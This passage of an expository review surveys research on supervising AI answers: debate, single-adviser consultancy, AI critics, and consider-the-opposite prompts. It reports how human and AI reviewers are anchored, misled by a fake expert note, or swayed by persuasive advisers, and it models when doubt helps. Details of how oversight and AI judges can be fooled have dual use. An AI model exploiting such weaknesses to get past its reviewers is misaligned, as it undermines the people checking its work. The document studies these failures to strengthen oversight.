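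People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, but only the first gain was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that people mostly adopted the AI's correct suggestions and didn't learn to overrule its wrong ones.

This sounds like the opposite of the DeepMind result, but the two sets of numbers look quite similar.

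| Kind of help | Gain where the AI was right | Gain where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence without a verdict (Jain and colleagues) | 8.0 points | 2.5 points, not significant |
| Two candidate answers (Xu and colleagues) | 17.4 points | 5.3 points, not significant |

In both experiments, people gained about three times as much where the AI was right, and neither showed a loss where it was wrong. Jain and colleagues call this help without over-reliance, while Xu and colleagues call it over-reliance. If over-reliance means that the AI leads people away from answers they would have got right alone, the averages show no sign of it in either experiment. People may still have accepted many of the AI's wrong answers, but they would have got most of those questions wrong anyway.

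Showing two candidate answers is also an imperfect way to present both sides. Many of the questions had more than two possible answers, so both candidates could be wrong. Xu and colleagues also found, from individual responses, that people anchored on the first suggestion and discounted the second, even when the second was correct. An organisation that shows reviewers two answers should therefore at least vary which one comes first.

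The suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people a specific idea to look for in a long text. On tedious questions, people tended to accept a suggestion without checking it. An argument that points to a particular sentence in the supplier's email should therefore help the manager more than one that requires reading a textbook on contract law.

### Debate before a judge

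Two arguments written separately may focus on different points. One might stress the matching price and the other the changed date, leaving the manager to work out which matters more. In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way of supervising AI, the systems making the two arguments respond to each other before a judge picks the winner. If one system calls the date a detail, the other can point out that the hotel wrote "but we need them in April". After a few rounds, the disagreement may narrow to whether a reply that changes the delivery date counts as acceptance. That is a smaller question than whether a contract exists, and the manager could look it up.

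Debate resembles dialectical inquiry, but its supporters hope for a correct verdict as well as a thorough discussion. Much of the research aims to use these verdicts to train AI systems. Each system tries to win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. If false claims are harder to defend than true ones, the system with the right answer should usually win, even when the judge knows less than either debater. That premise is open to doubt, because persuasive style can sway a judge whichever side is right. In a study with 369 participants, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found an average shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used persuasive style.

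The first experiments with human judges were disappointing. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues gave judges short debates about difficult questions on long texts that the judges couldn't read in full, and the debates didn't make the judges more accurate. Later work was more positive, according to the history in Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. When debaters could see a text hidden from the judge, judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser.

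In the single-adviser arrangement, which researchers call *consultancy*, one AI argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. This closely resembles the manager's situation, except that experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that in consultancies with human judges, many errors occurred because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent could have pointed to that evidence.

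Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used the same comparison for disputed claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Participants judged whether a claim was true, took part in three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o adviser, and judged the claim again. They could question the AI systems, which had access to scientific sources and cited them.

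Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with the single adviser. Much of the difference came from people who were initially right. Among those with mainstream views, the single adviser turned a right answer into a wrong one in 22.9% of sessions, compared with 8.6% for debate. Sceptics improved with both methods, with no significant difference between the two.

So debate protected people from an adviser who was wrong half the time. A reviewer of a good AI system faces an adviser who is usually right, and the paper's detailed results allow a rough estimate for that case. When the adviser defended the right answer, people finished right in 84% of sessions. When it defended the wrong one, they finished right in 37%. If people reacted in the same way to an adviser who was right with probability $p$, their accuracy would be

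$$0.84p+0.37(1-p).$$

| How often the adviser is right (deference baseline) | Accuracy with a single adviser | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 70% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 79% | 70% |

The debate column stays the same because each answer always has a debater defending it, whatever the AI would have said by itself. When the adviser is right about 70% of the time, a person would do equally well with the debate, with the adviser, or by accepting every answer the adviser gave. With a more accurate adviser, the person would do better with the adviser than with the debate, and better still by accepting everything it said.

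The estimate leaves out several things. People would probably trust an adviser more if they knew it was usually right. An AI that is honestly mistaken may also argue differently from one told to defend a falsehood, and judges might do better if they saw a debate and also knew which side the AI favoured. But the estimate shows why a win over this kind of adviser can't settle whether debate would help the manager. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which any oversight protocol with human judges had beaten a modern frontier model that argued for the answer it believed.

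Carro and colleagues used much stronger debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which argued about little-known developments in science and technology. Each person judged a single debate, and about half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a single adviser, again assigned a side, it changed little, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

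The improvement with debate is statistically significant, but the judges in that group started below 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing, and about half of their gain only brought them up to that level. Their final accuracy of 57.6% on two-answer questions is still low, even though they had read the best arguments a strong model could fit into three short turns for each side.

Combining judges' answers helped more. When the researchers grouped people's answers and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after. Letting judges discuss the debate added nothing further. Individual answers were also more likely to be right when the judge was confident. Among people who judged debates alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% of all answers were right, compared with 75% of answers given with a confidence of 85 or more out of 100. Only 27.6% of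 answers met that threshold, so an organisation that relied on confident verdicts would need another way to settle most of its cases.

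## Do these techniques work when the reviewer is an AI?

Most of the reviewers so far have been people, but AI systems now do much of the checking. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) explain that AI agents leave records too numerous, long and complex for people to grade, so developers increasingly have another model decide whether an agent succeeded. A hotel chain with thousands of such emails might have a second AI check the first AI's answers and show the manager only the ones it rejected.

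Both techniques would take little effort to use on an AI reviewer. Whether they would help depends partly on whether AI reviewers make mistakes in the same way people do.

### The pull of an earlier verdict

AI reviewers move towards verdicts they have seen. In Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts also listed an earlier score, which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4. When the prompt included this score, seven of the eight models gave lower scores, by an average of 0.03 to 0.71 points.

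This effect may differ somewhat from the one the wheel of fortune had on people, because the prompts with an earlier score also labelled the text a revised attempt. In a closer look at GPT-4.1 on one writing task, an earlier score of 1.0 had almost the same effect as one of 3.9, as if any sign of an earlier failure was enough. But on a summarisation task, higher earlier scores did lead to higher new ones.

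The researchers also had GPT-4.1 label messages for a company's compliance system and compared its labels with human ones. When the prompt included a wrong earlier label, the model switched to that label on 10% of the messages it had labeled correctly without it. GPT-4.1 corrected 22% of an older classifier's errors when it wasn't shown the classifier's labels, and 11% when it was.

A claimed expert opinion can sway AI judges even when they can check the evidence themselves. Brown and colleagues gave four AI judges tools to run code and inspect files, then added a sentence to the prompt claiming that a domain expert had already reviewed the work. The supposed expert always disagreed with the verdict the judge had reached without that sentence. Adding it overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the model and the task. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 rows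 of a database had been transferred correctly but still failed the work.

The two Claude judges in the experiment usually had the right facts even when the note misled them. In 67% to 75% of those cases, they reached the correct conclusion in their own words and then overrode it. This fits poorly with the theory behind consider-the-opposite, which holds that people make mistakes because contrary facts never come to mind. A judge that has already found the contrary facts and deferred to an expert may not need a longer list of them.

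Newer models may be harder to anchor with uninformative numbers. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models to estimate factual quantities after showing them a high or low number from an unrelated random generator. The numbers had very little effect on the estimates from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. For the much smaller Qwen3-8B, the gap between estimates made after high and low numbers was about 95% as large as the gap between the numbers themselves, measured on a logarithmic scale.

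But GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer too many of the questions for this to be a fair test. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which models resisted anchors when they were confident, even if their answers were wrong, and remained susceptible when they were unsure, even if their answers were right. A model that ignores a random number on a question it can easily answer may still defer on a harder one.

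### More thinking, or a reminder of the number

If anchoring came from hasty judgment, letting a model reason for longer should reduce it. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this on seven models from four families, using 30 short management scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a neutral version and a version designed to trigger the bias, for example by including an irrelevant number. The bias score ran from −1 to 1 and was positive when a model's answers shifted in the direction typical of people.

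Anchoring averaged 0.163 and was positive in all seven models. It did not reliably fall as the models reasoned for longer, but the range of reasoning lengths was limited. Some models did not keep to the requested limits, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens (short pieces of text) whatever the limit. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a cleaner test because it went from no reasoning to an average of about 620 tokens, and its overall susceptibility to the six biases stayed flat.

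Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering. This reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested for it, but only by 0.015 on average, about a tenth of the anchoring effect, and the reduction was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Anchoring fell in five of the seven models but rose in DeepSeek-V3.

Restating a number differs from consider-the-opposite because a model can repeat "30%" without asking whether 30% is too high, or knowing anything about the subject. If the instruction works, it may be because it draws attention to the number as something separate from the evidence. The scenarios also had no right answers, so the experiment measured how much the number influenced the answers, not how accurate they were.

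Earlier studies disagree on whether reasoning reduces anchoring. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) found that step-by-step reasoning, reflection and an instruction to ignore the anchor all failed on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found that no remedy removed anchoring, but reasoning reduced it the most.

Jhang came closer to averaging one person's guesses by asking the models for five weighted estimates in a single reply. The random number's pull on Qwen3-8B fell from 0.95 to 0.34, but its pull on gpt-oss-120b rose from 0.04 to 0.20. This wasn't a full test of dialectical bootstrapping, because Jhang didn't ask the models to assume that their first estimate was wrong.

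Telling an AI reviewer to disregard earlier verdicts has worked in some tests but not others. Among messages that GPT-4.1 otherwise gave the right compliance label, the warning cut the share it switched to the wrong label from 10% to 4%. The same warning did not help when GPT-4.1 scored a summary. A low earlier score reduced the new score by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. Step-by-step reasoning increased the reduction to 0.63 points.

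All the earlier labels in the compliance test were wrong, so a model could only gain by ignoring them. Brown and colleagues also measured the downside of ignoring advice. Without a warning, the expert's note overturned 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's right verdicts and corrected 30% of its wrong ones. A one-line instruction to reach its own conclusion cut these figures to 5% and 12%.

The instruction therefore saved 13 points where the judge had been right alone, and lost 18 where the note was right. If $j$ is the share of conflicts in which the judge's own verdict is the right one, the instruction improves accuracy only when

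$$13j>18(1-j),$$

or when $j$ is above 58%. An AI reviewer that is weaker than the system it checks could easily fall short of that.

### Telling an AI to look for contrary evidence

The closest test of consider-the-opposite comes from Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They built 1,000 small collections of documents about invented people and events, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Ten models searched the collections to answer questions such as who directed a fictional symposium in 2003.

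The first experiment changed only the order of the search results. The first page always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the misleading document first made nine of the ten models choose the wrong answer more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. Too many responses were missing from the tenth, Claude Fable 5, to tell whether it chose the wrong answer more or less often.

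When the researchers put all the evidence in the prompt, order had a detectable effect on only one model, Qwen3-Next. This removed the need to search, but it also gave the models full texts without using any of their three tool calls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of searching. Still, an organisation could reasonably give an AI reviewer the complete evidence when it fits in the prompt, as the hotel's two emails would.

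Another experiment was more like reviewing an answer. The user named a wrong answer, expressed some doubt about it, and asked the model to check. Some models were also instructed to "explicitly search for evidence against your current leading hypothesis", and others had to open a source for each candidate answer. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model | Effect of the wrong suggestion | Effect of adding "search for evidence against" | Effect of adding "read both sides" |
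|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | +40.0 | +21.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | +30.0 | +16.5 |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | +30.1 | +11.2 |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | +23.0 | +1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None detected | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −10.5 | −12.5 |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol to look for contrary evidence recovered nearly all the accuracy it had lost. The two GPT models had been searching for the name the user suggested, so they seldom found documents against it. This is much like the human failure that consider-the-opposite is meant to fix. MiniMax usually found the contrary documents without the instruction, but still often gave the wrong answer after opening them. With the instruction, it opened more of them and became less accurate. GLM-5 doesn't fit this pattern, since it also usually found the documents without the instruction but gained 30 points with it.

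These values of $g$ are large, but Xiao and Yu tested the instruction only after wrong suggestions, so nobody knows $l$, the accuracy lost when the suggestion is right. If the AI under review is right 90% of the time, an $l$ above 4.4 points would lower overall accuracy, even with GPT-5.6 Sol's 40-point gain. The instruction could undo some of the benefit of correct suggestions, which raised accuracy by 2 to 30.5 points compared with no suggestion.

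Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, borrowed two prompts from research on people. Eleven models had to discover a hidden rule about sets of three numbers by proposing new sets and learning whether they fit the rule. One prompt told the model to propose a set that was opposite in some way to its last one. The other told it to look for two complementary rules at once.

The paper reports that success rose from 42% to 56% on average, but its detailed results show that this average covers only the six models that reasoned before answering. Among the five that didn't, the "opposite" prompt raised success from about 19% to 25%, and the two-rule prompt lowered it to about 13%. The models were testing their own guesses, not reviewing another AI's answer, so the game doesn't test whether a reviewer would abandon a right answer.

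### Giving an AI reviewer a critic

The note that Brown and colleagues used worked somewhat like a devil's advocate, because it opposed the judge's verdict every time. Unlike a real devil's advocate, it gave no reasons and posed as an expert. At the rates measured for Sonnet 4.6 without a warning, the note would have improved accuracy only for a judge that was right less than 62.5% of the time.

*RedDebate* (2025) includes a purer version of the role, a "devil" model that must dispute other models' answers whether or not they are correct. The system is meant to make AI responses safer, not to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

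*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested a form of debate in which neither the solver nor the critic was assigned a side, so the critic was free to agree. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem and defended its solution, a critic of the same strength said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged the solution.

The critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings: Qwen3.5-122B with a 35B judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5. In those three, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and it rejected about as many right ones as before. This is one of the few results in which $g$ is clearly positive and $l$ is close to zero. A single critique produced nearly all of the improvement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

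In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its disagreement instead of testing it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a critic, a developer could measure whether it is more accurate than the judge and how much the judge still checks.

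Claims still need to be checked when more models review them. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) found that models sometimes dropped right answers during group discussions after reading other models' solutions, and that promising them a payoff for correct answers didn't significantly reduce this. In a case from *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a supposed security flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, even though some of them had the job of attacking such claims. One practical test showed that the flaw did not exist.

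### Faults in correct work

A model required to find a fault can usually find one. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, correct and faulty programs for more than 700 tasks. The models rejected correct programs more often when the prompt also required explanations and fixes than when it asked only for a yes or no.

The longest prompt asked for the verdict first, and for an explanation and a fix only if the verdict was "no", so the models hadn't written any objections when they gave their verdict. The request for an explanation and a fix seems to have been enough to make them expect a fault. A prompt to list reasons why an answer is wrong implies a fault more directly. Brown and colleagues found a similar bias. On four of their five sets of tasks, it was easier to persuade a judge to fail good work than to pass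 bad work.

Wording the request differently may reduce this risk. In the same experiments, telling the judge that a particular fault was present moved it far more than asking it to check for one. *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025) had the model first list what the program was required to do and then compare the code with the list, without asking for a fix. The model then wrongly rejected code less often. For the hotel, an AI reviewer would first list what a contract requires and then look for each item in the emails.

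Jin and Chen also propose testing both the original program and the model's "fix", so that an objection counts only if the code fails. This is a good safeguard for software, but a contract can't be tested this way.

### What carries over from people

Findings from human psychology may not carry over to AI reviewers. Of the six biases Kraishan tested, only anchoring clearly ran in the same direction as in humans. Four of the others leaned the opposite way in all seven models, although only the reversal of framing (the effect of describing the same choice as a gain or a loss) was statistically reliable.

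Like human reviewers, AI reviewers are pulled toward an earlier answer and face a trade-off between catching errors and losing right answers. The source of an opinion also affects how much weight they give it. Sonnet 4.6 gave the most weight to a claim attributed to a domain expert and the least to one attributed to an earlier AI judge, much as some people discount objections that come from a machine.

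Asking for reasons seems to affect AI reviewers differently from people. Students judged suggestions better when they had to justify each decision, but the AI code reviewers rejected more correct work when they had to explain and repair it. Difficulty in finding objections might be a useful clue for an expert, but it is unlikely to help a model that can write ten fluent objections to anything.

None of these experiments compared getting two objections from a person with getting several, or gave an AI reviewer the same arguments from both a sincere dissenter and an assigned one. They also didn't use a realistic mix of right and wrong answers to test a plain instruction to list reasons against an answer. That last experiment would be easier to run on AI reviewers than on people. A model can judge the same answer with and without the instruction and keep no memory of the first attempt, so researchers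 could see which right answers the instruction made it reject.

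## Do the gains last as questions get harder?

A technique that works on one set of questions may fail on a harder set, and organisations will most want an AI's help with questions their own staff find hard. "Harder" can mean three different things.

A question can be hard for the reviewer to check. The manager can easily check whether the emails mention a date, but not whether the AI has described contract law correctly. A question can also be one the AI often gets wrong. Finally, the AI can be far more capable than the reviewer, which tends to make its answers more accurate and its remaining mistakes more convincing.

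How hard a question is to check and how often the AI gets it wrong can change separately. If a solicitor replaced the manager, the question about the emails would become easier to check, but the AI would be wrong just as often. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and people recruited online judged the same tutoring decisions with an AI's label. Where the label was wrong, the online participants were wrong 75.5% of the time and the tutors 66.0%. Without an AI suggestion, the two groups did not differ significantly on that measure, so being able to answer a question may differ from being able to resist a wrong answer to it.

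How hard a task looks is also a poor guide to how often an AI fails at it, because AI systems sometimes fail at things people find easy. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people saw an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool. The average bid fell from $0.27 after one failure to $0.21 after five, but did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams and failures on hard ones.

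Some questions are hard only because checking the answers is tedious. Xu and colleagues saw people accept suggestions unchecked on questions like these. An instruction to look for objections might get people to do the checking, but it can't give them knowledge they lack, such as the contract law the manager would need.

### What general doubt gains and costs

A calculation shows why the same technique could help on some questions and do harm on others. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time on two-answer questions. The reviewer's impressions of how convincing its answers are follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $d/2$ for right answers and $-d/2$ for wrong ones, so $d$ is the reviewer's discrimination. With an acceptance threshold of $c$, the reviewer's accuracy is

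$$0.8\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d}{2}-c\right)+0.2\,\Phi\!\left(c+\tfrac{d}{2}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $x$. The first term counts right answers accepted and the second counts wrong answers rejected.

A reviewer with a threshold of −3 accepts nearly everything. A challenge that only creates general doubt raises the threshold without changing $d$. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold to −0.7.

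| How well the reviewer can check | Accuracy at −3 | Accuracy at −0.7 | Extra wrong answers corrected (g) | Extra right answers lost (l) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well (d = 2) | 80.5% | 88.8% | 59.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Moderately (d = 1) | 80.1% | 79.2% | 41.5 points | 11.5 points |
| Badly (d = 0.5) | 80.0% | 72.8% | 32.3 points | 17.0 points |

For an AI that is right 80% of the time, $g$ has to exceed $4l$. When the reviewer can check well, $g$ is 13 times $l$, but when the reviewer checks badly, it is less than twice $l$. The break-even point, where $g = 4l$, is at a $d$ of about 1.1.

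If an experiment mixed equal numbers of the easiest and hardest questions in the table, overall accuracy would rise from 80.2% to 80.8%. The researchers might conclude that the challenge did almost nothing, even though it raised accuracy by eight points on one half of the questions and lowered it by seven on the other.

The reviewer could do better with a different threshold for each kind of question. If the AI is right with probability $p$ and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best threshold is

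$$c^*=-\frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, the best threshold is −0.69 when $d$ is 2 and −2.77 when $d$ is 0.5. But even at the best threshold, a reviewer with a $d$ of 0.5, who can barely check an answer, is right only 80.02% of the time, practically the same as the deference baseline.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a more general formula that includes the costs of errors. If a missed error is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold for a $d$ of 0.5 rises from −2.77 to +1.62, and the reviewer should accept only about 7% of answers. The decision then depends almost entirely on the stakes and the AI's accuracy rather than on what the reviewer thinks of the answer. Such a reviewer should pass the question to someone who can check it.

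Help that raises $d$, such as a critic who points to the decisive sentence in an email, doesn't have the same drawback. Both terms in the accuracy formula grow with $d$, so raising it at a fixed threshold can't make the reviewer less accurate. But it hardly helps a reviewer who accepts nearly everything. At a threshold of −3, raising $d$ from 0.5 to 2 adds less than half a percentage point to accuracy. The reviewer also has to be willing to reject an answer, so a little general doubt may be useful alongside better evidence.

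The AI's accuracy matters separately from how well the reviewer can check. The next table gives accuracy before and after the same rise in the threshold, from −3 to −0.7.

| | AI right 60% of the time | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check (d = 2) | 60.9% → 82.0% | 80.5% → 88.8% | 95.1% → 93.9% |
| Hard to check (d = 0.5) | 60.1% → 62.8% | 80.0% → 72.8% | 95.0% → 80.4% |

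Doubt can help slightly even on hard-to-check questions if the AI often gets them wrong. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same amount of doubt does harm even when the answers are easy to check. As an AI becomes more capable than its reviewer, it will probably become more accurate and its errors will become harder to see. Both changes make general doubt less useful.

### Whether reviewers adjust their threshold

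If reviewers knew which answers they couldn't check, they could defer on those and be sceptical about the rest. In the half-and-half example, that would raise overall accuracy to 84.4%. The evidence suggests people don't make this adjustment well.

*Beyond AI advice* estimates discrimination and thresholds from ten datasets. When judging whether hotel reviews were genuine, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. People who received the AI's advice would have been more accurate if they had accepted more of it. In the datasets that allowed the comparison, people who did badly on their own were not systematically more willing to accept advice than people who did well.

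The hotel reviews also show that an oversight protocol can fail when people find the questions too hard. Sending disagreements to a second person generally worked better than giving the first person advice with an explanation, but it did worse in three of 16 comparisons. All three came from the hotel reviews, where the second person was also close to guessing.

Raees and Papangelis cite research in which people without expertise relied more on AI as tasks became more complex, and treat this as inappropriate. Under the threshold model, however, it may be appropriate, because relying more on the AI is the right response to a question one can't check, as long as the AI is still accurate on such questions.

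AI reviewers may adjust their threshold in the wrong direction as problems get harder. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that language models recognised fewer right answers on harder problems, while the share of wrong answers they caught followed no predictable pattern. In the threshold model, if reviewers accept a smaller share of right answers but catch the same share of wrong ones, $d$ has fallen and the threshold has risen, whereas the best threshold for an accurate AI would have fallen.

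The same experiments separated the difficulty of the problem from the strength of the model that answered it. When stronger models wrote the answers, reviewers caught substantially fewer of the wrong answers and accepted only slightly more of the right ones. This supports the idea that a more capable AI makes errors that are harder to spot.

### Gains from what people already knew

One of the most encouraging early results may have depended on questions that weren't very hard for the reviewers. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) used *sandwiching*, in which the AI knows more than the people who use it but less than experts. Participants answered four-option questions after chatting with a model. On exam questions from many subjects, people alone and the model alone were each right 57.2% of the time, while people working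 with the model were right 75.4% of the time.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that participants may simply have answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model, rather than catching its errors by questioning it. On the exam questions, participants who ended up right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, against 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8.

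These averages are weak evidence by themselves. People probably ask more about questions they find hard, so longer conversations could go with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. But a rough calculation also supports the simpler explanation. If participants either know an answer or guess among four options, they must know about 43% of the answers to score 57.2% alone. If they give those answers and accept the model's answer to every other question, and the model is right on 57.2% of those other questions too, they will score about 76%, which is almost exactly what they did score.

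The match is partly luck. The model may have done worse on the questions people didn't know, and participants could have gotten better answers from it through prompting, since the researchers' best automatic prompting raised its accuracy to 65.6%. Still, participants could have achieved this result without finding a flaw in the model's reasoning.

The study also gave participants five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words. The same calculation predicts 72% accuracy on this reading task, and participants reached 76.8%. Recchia and colleagues found no link between conversation length and accuracy on this task. Participants could ask the model for a quotation and look it up in the story, so some of the gain may well have come from real checking.

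Bowman and colleagues started with five participants for each of two tasks and dropped one from each, because those two did far better alone than the others and better than the model. They warned that this could hide cases where the model's help was useless. They also revealed the right answer after every question, which reviewers of a real AI can't count on.

Reviewers' own knowledge will help them less as AI systems come to know nearly all of it. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, participants knew little about the topics and ended below the deference baseline.

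### Twenty minutes of research

Those participants may only have needed more time and outside sources. In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers both. Each answered 48 questions with two answer choices, on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban. For each question, they estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and estimated again. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

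Half of the participants also received questions that GPT-4 had written, which they could research to check its answer. This is a mild form of challenge because the reviewer learns where to look but isn't told that anything is wrong.

Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it, a difference that wasn't significant. Neither group did better than it would have by accepting every answer.

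More worryingly, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and confirming them can make the conclusion seem more credible. In the hotel case, the manager might look up the meaning of "Agreed", find that the AI had explained it correctly, and become more confident that there was a contract.

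Bias may not be the whole explanation. The easiest sources to find may have pointed towards the wrong answer on some questions, in which case an unbiased searcher would have become more confident in it too. Separating these explanations would require comparing the participants with many people who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer, but only ten people did so. They were right 73% of the time on average, but their scores varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 participants who saw GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%.

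Given that average, it might be better to keep the research independent of the AI. If people's errors and the AI's were unrelated, and a second unaided researcher settled every disagreement, the final answer would be right about 83% of the time. The real figure would probably be lower, because people and AI systems tend to struggle with some of the same questions.

The list of research questions slightly reduced people's accuracy. By the end, people who had the list had moved towards GPT-4's wrong answers as much as people without it, but had moved less towards its right answers. This finding was exploratory, and the harm to accuracy appeared only in the first wave of participants. In the second wave, which was smaller, the researchers paid $15 for each right answer and changed the instructions, and they found no difference between the groups.

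The list itself was part of the problem, because experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to lead a non-expert's research in a useful direction. A better list might have raised discrimination, so the study is stronger evidence against weak guidance than against guidance in general.

### Stronger advisers and weaker judges

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied what happens as the AI becomes better at arguing. Judges answered questions about stories that only the AI models had read, with help from either a debate or a single adviser assigned an answer to defend. To make a model more persuasive, the researchers generated several versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most likely to win.

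AI judges became less accurate as a single adviser became more persuasive, but more accurate when there were two debaters and both became more persuasive. Greater persuasiveness helped the single adviser most when it defended a wrong answer, but in debates it helped the side with the right answer more. In the threshold model, a more persuasive adviser lowers $d$ when nobody answers it and can raise $d$ when an equally persuasive opponent does. Human judges, who weren't part of that comparison, were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with a single adviser.

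These questions were hard only because the judges couldn't read the story. The researchers had chosen questions that everyone answered correctly when given the text and enough time. The judges could also trust that verified quotations were real, so one good quotation could settle a question. A reviewer who has all the documents but can't understand them wouldn't get the same benefit.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also tested questions on which the judge and the debaters had the same information and differed only in ability. All the debaters were Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was less accurate after a debate than when it answered alone. GPT-3.5 was somewhat more accurate after a debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant change. When Gemini 1.5 Pro was the judge, debate made it less accurate. So debate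 seemed to help, if at all, when the judge was weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them.

Kenton and colleagues then let the AI choose which answer to argue for, which is closer to the manager's situation. It chose the right answer on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type. Adding an opponent made judges much better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers and somewhat worse at accepting its right ones. On questions where the judge had the same information as the AI, the opponent made little difference to the strongest judge's accuracy but lowered that of the weaker judges. The threshold model predicts this pattern, because a judge who can't check answers well rejects more right ones for every error caught.

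Judges were worse at rejecting wrong answers the AI had chosen itself than wrong answers the researchers had assigned to it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that an AI's own mistakes tend to be on harder questions, while assigned mistakes fall on easy and hard questions alike. Experiments with planted errors may therefore overestimate how many real errors a challenge would catch.

These models are far weaker than those of late 2026, but newer results are also mixed. Carro and colleagues also had several weaker models judge their debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after it read the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that wasn't quite statistically significant. People gained from the debates even though they were probably further behind the debaters than the model judges were, so the size of the gap doesn't by itself predict whether debate will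 help.

Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how the gap in playing strength between the overseer and the AI under oversight affected success in four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. According to Elasky and colleagues' summary, debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success in every game fell as the AI under oversight became stronger. Recchia and colleagues point out that the difficulty of the debated questions stayed the same, so stronger judges may have won more often because they already knew the answers, without being any better at judging the arguments.

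### Varying difficulty and the challenge together

Experiments that vary both the difficulty of the questions and the challenge are very rare. Ma and colleagues came close by testing a devil's advocate with one AI that was 90% accurate and another that was 65% accurate, but they varied only how often the AI was wrong, not how hard the items were to check. Anthis and colleagues varied where and how often the AI failed, but didn't give participants a reason to doubt any particular answer.

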